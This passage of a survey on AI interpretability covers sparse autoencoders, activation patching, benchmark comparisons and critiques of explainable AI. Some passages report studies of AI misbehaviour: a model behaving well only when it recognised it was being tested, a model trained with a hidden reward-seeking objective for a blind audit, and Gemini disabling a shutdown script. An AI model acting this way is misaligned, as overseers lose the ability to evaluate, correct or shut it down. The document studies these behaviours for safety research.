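The first neuron responds to all three features, so its activity alone is ambiguous. But the next layer can read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU. If only $a$ is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If $a$ and $b$ are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for text, since most sentences touch on very few of the subjects a model represents.

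### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from a network's activations. It is a small separate network with one hidden layer, which is much wider than the layer under study. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it with the equations

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

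where $x$ is an activation of the original network, $z$ lists how active each SAE feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second counts the active features. If $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

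Training needs no labels. Afterwards, researchers or another language model name each feature based on the texts that activate it, such as "baseball". The name is based only on a correlation. To test the name, researchers can set the feature to a high value while the model writes, a technique called steering. If the model then brings up baseball in reply to an unrelated request, the feature influences the output in the way its name implies. This does not show that the model relies on the same feature when it writes about baseball without steering.

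### Activation patching and attribution graphs

Activation patching tests where a model holds the information it uses. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the second run with one activation copied from the first. Let $s$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{Colosseum}}}{s_{\text{Eiffel}} - s_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

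If $s$ is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the patch, the effect is $6/8$, or 75%. The researcher can claim that the patched activation carries enough information to move the answer most of the way from Rome to Paris. Other activations may carry the same information, so a component may matter even if patching it has little effect.

Patching every activation in a large model takes too long, so researchers often estimate each patch's effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the score. This method applies gradient-times-input inside the network and has the same weakness where the function is flat.

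An attribution graph describes several steps of a computation for one prompt. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble SAEs and use sparse features to imitate what a layer computes. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weak links. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the capital of", the graph might contain a path from "Colosseum" to a "Rome" feature and on to the answer "Italy". Because the transcoders approximate the original layers, the path is a hypothesis about how the original model reaches its answer. A researcher can test it by replacing the "Rome" feature with a "Paris" feature in the original model and checking whether the answer becomes "France".

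### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found a misalignment rate of 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. It also describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being evaluated and subtracted it while the model was running, which raised the misalignment rate to about 8%.

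Reading the model's output could have shown that it suspected a test, but not whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. The intervention showed that it did. The figure of 8% is less certain, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and may have disturbed the model in other ways. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with SAE features "controlled damage", and the same worry applies here.

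### A blind audit

Researchers who already know what is hidden in a model can easily find a feature that seems to reveal it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would be rated highly by a reward model, the network that scores answers during training. Four teams that knew neither the objective nor the training method then investigated the model.

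Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

The result is good evidence that access helps an auditor, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game, and took this as a sign that tasks where interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than people had thought.

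### Comparisons with simple baselines

Auditing is hard to score, so other researchers have compared SAEs on narrower tasks with methods that need less computation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and make a model include it in an answer. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 models. A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

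For detection, the measure was AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
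| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |
| Integrated gradients | not tested | 0.426 |

Difference in means is about the simplest method possible. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. With 144 labelled examples per concept, it beat the SAEs at both tasks.

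Using the same labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs therefore often contained a useful feature for a concept, but automatic labelling had given the concept's name to a different feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor names explain part of the SAEs' weak performance. However, choosing features this way did not improve steering, and counting words detected concepts almost as well as the selected features.

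Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the AxBench comparison was unfair to SAEs. They named features by matching them to user tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, and kept only the best matches. With tags from several forums, steering came close to the LoRA result in AxBench but remained below prompting. This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench results suggested. But the method selects the most promising features, and it needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

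In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. They compared SAEs with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to depend less on accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar types of message. Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar messages. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar messages. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

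Marks objected that this experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, a test that even a perfect SAE might fail. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with 20 features, but Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. Those probes were significantly worse on unfamiliar messages too, so the SAE had lost information relevant to the task.

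*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of classification tasks. SAEs occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simple methods did not consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

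### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

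The training objective helps explain how this can happen. Suppose two features often occur together at their usual strengths. Each time they do, an SAE that represents them separately incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while an SAE with one merged feature for the pair incurs only $\lambda$ and reconstructs the activation equally well. The objective therefore favors the merged feature, even if later layers of the network use the two originals for different purposes.

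These failures matter less if the aim is to find something worth investigating. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Someone who knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe, but an SAE can help find concepts that nobody thought to label. Nanda's team gives the example of features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

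This distinction explains most of the results, including the failures in AxBench, where the concepts were known in advance. But claims of discovery need baselines too. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could also detect that kind of flaw.

### The pragmatic turn

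Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The team later concluded that it could not tell what a lower reconstruction error meant for understanding a model, and it gave SAE research lower priority in March 2025. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* dropped complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal. It proposed that researchers instead choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

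One of the team's own investigations shows how much simple methods can explain without any analysis of a network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

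The test-awareness study supports the same policy. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that simple steering worked better in that study than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Critics think the new aim gives up too much. One reader replied to the team that the most important discoveries rarely have a predictable use, and that Newton could not have planned his work around one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods for studying internals require more resources than methods that use only inputs and outputs. If researchers test both on the same tasks, they will keep whichever methods score well, including those that explain nothing.

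The team answers that a task can itself measure understanding. The auditing game does so, as does any experiment in which researchers predict a model's behavior and could be wrong. The team also agrees that some researchers should continue with curiosity-driven work, but the two sides still disagree about how many. Neither has evidence that could settle the question, because a basic discovery that would justify years of unmeasured work may not have happened yet.

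### A break with explainable AI or a continuation

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which were increasingly criticized. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this was a break from earlier work in computer vision, where heatmaps were the dominant method. They see more continuity in language processing, where researchers had been studying neurons, attention and probes for years before Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021. Some of those researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

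The term "mechanistic interpretability" has become ambiguous. It can refer to research on causal mechanisms, to any study of a model's internals, to the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety, or to interpretability research in general. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish mechanistic work from attribution methods by the question a researcher is trying to answer. Researchers use attribution methods to learn why a model made a particular decision, while those doing mechanistic work study how it solves a general class of problems.

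Mechanistic research and post-hoc explanation differ more in their questions than in their methods. Mechanistic researchers now use gradient attributions, and LRP has always assigned relevance to hidden neurons as it propagates relevance back to the pixels. Samek's group used this in concept relevance propagation, which passes relevance only through chosen hidden neurons. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept, showing where in the image the network detected it.

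Critics of explainable AI also differ on how to classify research into internal mechanisms. Moshkovitz and colleagues count both sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc explanation, but they criticize methods that claim to help users and exempt work that only seeks scientific understanding. Afroogh and colleagues keep technical analysis of models as one of their four replacements for explainable AI.

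Moshkovitz and colleagues are right that sparse autoencoders are post-hoc, since researchers train them separately on a finished network. But unlike heatmaps, mechanistic explanations predict what will happen when researchers change the network's internals, which gives researchers more ways to prove them wrong.

### The same faithfulness problems

Methods for studying a network's internals share several problems with heatmaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Similarly, some heatmaps looked the same after researchers randomised a network's weights. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs learn different features even when trained on the same data.

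The suppressor problem arises even in SAEs. The encoder has to detect a feature despite interference from others, so it may give weight to directions that only cancel noise, like the second microphone in the earlier example. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues on this point and therefore treat the decoder's directions as the features.

Madsen and colleagues, who build a rival kind of model, add that a feature may help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the network's computation. Interventions are the best available way to test this, but they can also mislead. A patched or steered activation may differ from any that the network produces by itself, much as SHAP can create unrealistic inputs. The response then shows what the network can do in an artificial state, which may differ from what it does in normal use.

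Smaller interventions and tests on many prompts reduce this risk, but researchers still have to leave out most of the computation, because a complete causal account of a large network would be too long for anyone to read. Rudin's objection to simplified explanations therefore applies here too.

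## The case for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them

Any readable account of a large network leaves something out, so some researchers think that people who depend on AI systems should ask for evidence that the outputs are right, however those systems work internally. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh and colleagues argue for what they call verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without making claims about its internals. The xxAI book has almost the same title, but its editors wanted to extend explainable AI, whereas Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to move on from it.

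### The target of the criticism

The paper has 49 authors, including Haufe, who worked on suppressor variables, and Karimi, who worked on causal recourse. They criticise post-hoc explanations of complex systems, such as deep networks and language models, when the purpose is to give users the right amount of trust, a purpose they take from DARPA's programme. "Users" includes doctors and regulators as well as laypeople, but not developers. The criticism doesn't cover models that are interpretable by design, or uses such as compression, where no user sees the relevance scores.

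Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance to explain a black box. They add, much as Rudin did, that a completely faithful second model would leave no black box to explain. This definition makes every post-hoc explanation either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, so it already contains much of their conclusion. The definition fits LIME well but gradients less well, because a gradient is an exact property of the original network, even if people often misread it.

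### Whether an explanation can be both faithful and understandable

The central argument, made by Afroogh and colleagues, is that explainable AI cannot give people explanations that are both true and useful. A faithful explanation of a large network has to include so much technical detail that most users cannot follow it, while a simple one omits or distorts what the network does and leaves users thinking they understand it.

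They also offer a formal version, which they compare to Russell's paradox, the contradiction that arises from the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Let $M_1$ be the black box, $M_2$ the model that explains it, and $P$ the set of all explanatory models that are incomplete or unfaithful. If $M_2$ is outside $P$, it makes $M_1$ interpretable, and the two-model arrangement becomes unnecessary. If $M_2$ is in $P$, its relation to $M_1$ remains unclear and needs a third model to explain it. The third model either matches completely, which again makes the arrangement unnecessary, or requires a fourth, and so on without end.

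Neither branch contains a contradiction. An explanation that makes a model fully understandable has succeeded, even if nobody needs it afterwards. The endless series arises only if every incomplete explanation needs another one to explain it. A road map leaves out most of the landscape, but drivers can check it against the roads without a second map. Similarly, a developer can measure how often LIME's linear model agrees with the original model on nearby inputs.

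The informal dilemma is harder to dismiss, but it is a matter of degree. The set $P$ contains both false explanations and true but incomplete ones. Suppose a developer deletes the word "Posting" from a message and the newsgroup classifier changes its answer. The explanation "Without this word, the answer would have been different" is then short, easy to understand and true, although it leaves out almost everything else about the classifier.

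Some philosophers defend such incomplete explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts that the field has put interpretability ahead of completeness, and sometimes ahead of realism, but argues that this approach is broadly right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' practical understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy needs experimental evidence, and Afroogh and colleagues cite a trial in which explanations did not help clinicians recognise a biased model.

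The trade-off gets worse as the model and the question get bigger. It is easy to explain one word in one message accurately. But someone who wants a general reason to trust a language model's medical advice will get either a very long explanation or a selective one, and cannot tell what a selective one omits. The dilemma is therefore serious for the purpose that Afroogh and colleagues criticise, but much less so for a developer with a specific question.

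### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Rudin had already warned that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Afroogh and colleagues argue that users constantly confuse the two, because developers offer explanations to doctors and scientists who want to know about diseases or the climate. A radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good heatmap highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found, so it does not help with that decision.

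In another of their examples, a language model assigned imaging protocols in neuroradiology. Integrated gradients highlighted certain words, and the model's performance dropped sharply when researchers removed them. Experts reviewing the results found that many of the highlighted words were generic or procedural, and that clinically decisive words were often not highlighted. The model may have relied on the wrong words, the attributions may have been incomplete, or the removal test may have missed other words that mattered. Afroogh and colleagues point out that an explanation gives people a second thing to troubleshoot, and people may not know whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

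One could reply that a method for explaining models shouldn't have to explain diseases. Afroogh and colleagues ask why, in that case, the field seeks doctors' trust. But doctors can have good reasons to care about the model itself. For instance, if it relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, they have a reason to distrust it at other hospitals, even though knowing about the mark doesn't help explain the disease.

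### Four directions for research

Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work to replace explanations for users. The main one, Interactive AI, involves experts in building and checking a system. Doctors, for example, would help choose the training data for a medical model, give feedback during development and test its predictions by agreed procedures. Review panels would certify how it performs under controlled conditions, and auditors would track its accuracy in different settings. Laypeople would rely on the system because experts they already trust had checked it.

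A second line of research, AI epistemology, would work out when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge and how to peer review and replicate such results. User-sensible AI would give different groups their own ways to use verified outputs, usually through a professional. A child might get help from a child development specialist, and a patient from a clinician.

The fourth, model-centred interpretability, keeps most of the existing technical research, so the break with explainable AI is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Model-centred interpretability includes models that are interpretable by design, mechanistic interpretability, and even LIME and SHAP, as long as developers use them to study and improve models. Afroogh and colleagues object to presenting the results to users as the reasons for a decision.

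They also consider a compromise in which experts check the explanations. They reject it because an expert's approval cannot make an unfaithful explanation faithful, and would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". This objection is fair if the experts judge whether an explanation sounds medically sensible, but weaker if they test whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

For AI agents, which choose which tools to use and in what order, Afroogh and colleagues recommend keeping tamper-resistant logs and having software enforce rules while the agents run. They expect post-hoc explanations to oversimplify the interactions between several agents. A log records events as they happen, and people can use it to answer some questions about why they happened, such as which agent deleted a file and on whose instruction.

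### Trust without understanding

Acetaminophen (paracetamol) has relieved pain for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Afroogh and colleagues use the drug to argue that people can reasonably trust something they do not understand, as do Babic, Cohen and Savulescu in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). Patients take it because clinical trials have shown that it works and because they trust doctors and regulators. Babic and colleagues, citing earlier work by the philosopher Alex John London, put particular weight on these institutions. People would not trust an approved drug if they believed the regulator had no interest in their safety.

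The history of medicine also shows that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials proved them wrong.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether AI has a "black box problem" at all. One argument is that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures what they stand for. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes "how their neurons are firing". This would explain what caused the answer but would not justify it. Fleisher also sees little agreement about the terms, but thinks philosophers can give a unified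 account of them by starting from the concept of understanding.

Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve that goal in another way. A hospital that wants to know whether a model misses a disease more often in women than in men can count the missed cases in each group. An attribution for sex would not show this, because sex might be a suppressor variable. Krishnan does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

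Holding AI systems to the standard used for drugs would require more than a high test score. A randomised trial compares patients who received a drug with similar patients who did not. A typical test of an AI model only compares its outputs with known answers, which does not show that patients do better when their doctors use it. Developers may also update a model every few months, while an approved tablet stays the same. And regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but people use a general-purpose language model for almost anything.

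### What a clean test record can establish

Testing has the advantage that its results come with a known margin of error. If a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

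The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula for series of more than 30 patients, to remind surgeons who reported no deaths or complications that the true risk was not zero. For a surgeon with 60 successful operations, the upper limit on the risk is still 5%.

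Testing for rare but serious failures requires many more cases. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million cases without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Even a 0.1% failure rate could mean a thousand errors in a million decisions.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the formula requires independent cases and a constant probability of failure. If 3,000 scans come from 100 patients, with 30 scans each, the results may be so closely related that the effective number of cases is nearer to 100, which raises the limit to 3%. An overall result may also hide problems in a small group. If 60 of the 3,000 cases involve patients with a particular condition, the limit for those patients is 5%.

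The formula also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose 2% of the patients a system is used on are of a kind that never appeared in the test. The system might fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be about 2.1%, even though it made no errors in the test.

### Shortcuts in the test data

A larger test doesn't help if its cases contain the same misleading cue as the training data. A million more posts from the same newsgroup collection would have given a more precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy without exposing its reliance on "Posting". In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that the models will work in other settings.

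Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. The network was right that these patients were less likely to die under current practice, and a test on hospital records would confirm it. But if a hospital used the predictions to decide who could go home, patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had kept them alive.

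Careful certification would avoid part of this danger by approving the network only for predictions under current practice. Tests at other hospitals, or after a change in treatment, might reveal the rest. But someone has to choose which changes to test, and looking inside a model can suggest some. For example, a developer who learns that asthma lowers the predicted risk can ask doctors why.

AI systems that recognise tests present a similar difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, and more tests of the same kind could have produced the same result. By changing something inside the model, researchers learned that its awareness of being tested affected its behaviour.

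Afroogh and colleagues can accept both examples, since they recommend checks in varied settings and want developers to keep studying models for debugging and safety. Their position is strongest when it combines these checks with the study of models, because anyone relying on output tests alone would have to anticipate every important difference between the test and actual use.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

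A certificate describes a system's record over many cases, so a person disputing one decision can't use it to find out whether that decision was wrong. If a model wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand, for example, the certificate doesn't show which applicant that was. Afroogh and colleagues count helping users contest incorrect decisions among the aims of post-hoc explanation, but none of their four directions sets out how users would do so without such explanations.

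Other critics question whether explanations could serve this purpose. Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that an explanation must meet certain conditions before anyone can have a moral or legal duty to provide it, and that current methods often fail to meet them and may be unable to. Taylor also doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

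Babic and colleagues think that people affected by automated decisions need a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the action. An appeals court examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really went on in the judge's mind. They argue that an organisation should likewise have to show that its system's decisions are morally acceptable, even if nobody can say how the system reached them.

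The main example is a queue for kidney transplants. Tom, a patient, is 57th out of 100 and wants to know why. A justification might refer to how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would bring. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the rest go to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, who is Black, could challenge this queue without knowing anything about the algorithm.

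The objection is easy to make in that version because the pattern is blatant and Tom can see the whole queue. Suppose instead that the queue is fair overall, but the hospital has entered one of Tom's test results incorrectly. Tom is then in the wrong place even though the general justification is sound. A list of the facts the system used would reveal the mistake. If the facts are right but the system handles an unusual combination of them badly, the list won't help, and somebody has to assess the case again. The comparison with an appeals court is weak here because a trial judge, unlike a black box, gives reasons for the particular decision.

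Babic and colleagues also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system that lowers patients' chances of fair treatment by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use the example to show that people may understand a system and still not trust it. They are right, but the example also shows why understanding is valuable. Anyone who read the rules would see the penalty and have good reason to complain, whereas an expert who tested only the outputs would have to think of comparing drivers of red sports cars with everyone else to find it.

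Human review can give people some recourse without an explanation of the model. In a review of arguments about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. When a clinician makes the final decision, a patient can at least ask that clinician to reconsider. Verification also gives considerable power to the experts who do it. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased and that powerful interests may capture the process, so they call for diverse, transparent panels in which the public can take part. Such panels could help people challenge a system's certificate, but a patient who disputes a single result still needs someone with the time and authority to re-examine it.

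## The case for starting from who needs an explanation and why

A patient who disputes a model's result, the doctor who has to act on it and the developer who may have to correct the model want different things explained. Some researchers therefore think that explainable AI should start with who needs an explanation and why, and only then choose a method. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, argue that the field has neglected the question "explainable to whom?"

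So far, developers have been the main users of explanations. For *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) brought together 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers for a day, and concluded that organisations used explanations to debug models, not to make them transparent to outsiders. Participants described problems that a score for each input feature would not have solved. One, from healthcare, wanted to know how certain a model was, because doctors understand some diseases much better than others. Another said that front-line officials, such as those who check whether farmers follow the rules, lose confidence in a model they can't override. A third had no procedure for correcting language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris.

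### Aims before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues turned this kind of complaint into a programme for machine learning researchers in a position paper for ICML 2026. The ten authors include Rudin, who made the case for interpretable models. They argue that the field worked in the wrong order, developing methods before settling what the methods were for and how to tell whether they worked. As a result, researchers cannot easily compare their findings or build on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues would let work on methods continue but give priority to four connected problems: definitions, properties, evaluations and applications.

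The definition of an explanation method should state what the method explains and to whom. LIME users choose how close an altered copy must be to the original input to count, but nobody has specified what that choice should control in the explanation. Counterfactual explanations have a clearer definition, because anyone with access to the model can test whether a proposed change to the input alters the output.

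The properties an explanation needs depend on its purpose. Faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, a counterfactual may faithfully show that a loan applicant would have been approved if they were ten years younger, but it is useless as advice because the applicant can't change their age. A regulator's audit may need explanations that stay stable under small changes, while a developer debugging a model may care more about speed.

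Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating automated scores of explanation quality as hypotheses about what helps people. Suppose a team wants heatmaps to help developers find mislabelled images. It could give one group of developers heatmaps with high faithfulness scores and another group heatmaps with low scores, then count the mislabelled images each group finds. If both groups do equally well, the score is a poor stand-in for success at this task, even if it measures something else precisely. If the group with high-scoring heatmaps does better, later researchers can use the score for this task without recruiting people every time.

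The fourth problem, application, is what people can do with an explanation. A developer can change the training data or the weights. A doctor usually has no authority to retrain a model, but might be able to flag an error or impose a safety rule. Moshkovitz and colleagues want systems to specify who may change what, and how their feedback reaches the model.

They end with a checklist for papers on explainability. A paper should have a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that suits the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They accept that perhaps no existing paper meets all five criteria, but they give examples for each.

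### What researchers publish and what practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers from 2023–2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. They repeated this process on 187 papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). The table gives the percentage of papers that made each claim.

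| Claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method is the main contribution | 77 | 77 | 66 |
| Experiments test faithfulness | 56 | 62 | 55 |
| The paper proposes a new evaluation measure | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| The paper includes a user study | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| The paper defines explainability mathematically | 11 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers checked the language model's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and they agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. Errors matter most for the low percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for a tenth of the papers without a user study, the measured share would be 10% even if no paper had one. The finding that most papers propose new methods is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 11% for user studies.

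The mix of papers is a bigger limitation. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods that are presented as helping users, but only about 25% of the papers in their survey were presented as mainly about post-hoc explanation, and about 50% as mainly about models that are interpretable by design. Mechanistic interpretability, some of which they exempt from their criticism, accounted for 19%, though these categories can overlap. The survey therefore describes the habits of the whole field better than those of the researchers they criticise. It also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

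The survey of practitioners covers post-hoc methods more directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues focused on the 34 of 43 respondents who had used such methods, about 70% of whom worked in academia. Most of these 34 found explanations helpful, but 44.1% did not know how to check their quality, and 23.5% had not checked whether their explanations were correct. When choosing a method, 52.9% went by ease of use or good documentation and 47.1% by popularity, while only 29.4% cited rigorous research. The respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

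People can benefit from explanations they cannot check, as long as they then test the model itself. But 58.8% of respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, and a user who trusts a model more may never run a test that would expose a bad explanation.

Nine other respondents had used only interpretable models, and seven of them reported significant help. They had chosen those models themselves, so this is weak evidence that such models are more useful.

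### The XAI 2.0 manifesto

Other researchers see many of the same gaps but do not put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) is a manifesto of 27 open problems in nine categories. Its 19 authors include computer scientists, philosophers and legal scholars, and two of them, Samek and Holzinger, co-edited the xxAI book.

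Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, they say it is unclear how to evaluate explanations and what the field's terms should mean. They also acknowledge that heatmaps leave much of the interpretation to the reader. In one example, a heatmap of a 20-year-old's face marks the teeth as evidence for the class "young adult". The reader can't tell whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile.

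In their manifesto, Longo and colleagues describe the field as "alive and useful" and point to applications in medicine, finance, forestry and education. Their first category of problems is how to explain new types of AI, which continues the xxAI plan to look beyond image classifiers. They treat evaluation as one problem among many, but Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers need to solve it to know whether a new method is an improvement. Moshkovitz and colleagues have the stronger argument about priorities, because the applications show that many people use explanations, but not that the explanations improved their decisions.

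### Evidence for and against several answers

A doctor trying to work out which disease a patient has may get limited help from an explanation of a model's top answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet most explainable AI works like Bluster, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) sums up as "recommend and defend".

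Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. The system may help narrow down the options, but the person decides which ones to investigate. The system presents the evidence for and against each option, including those the model rates as unlikely.

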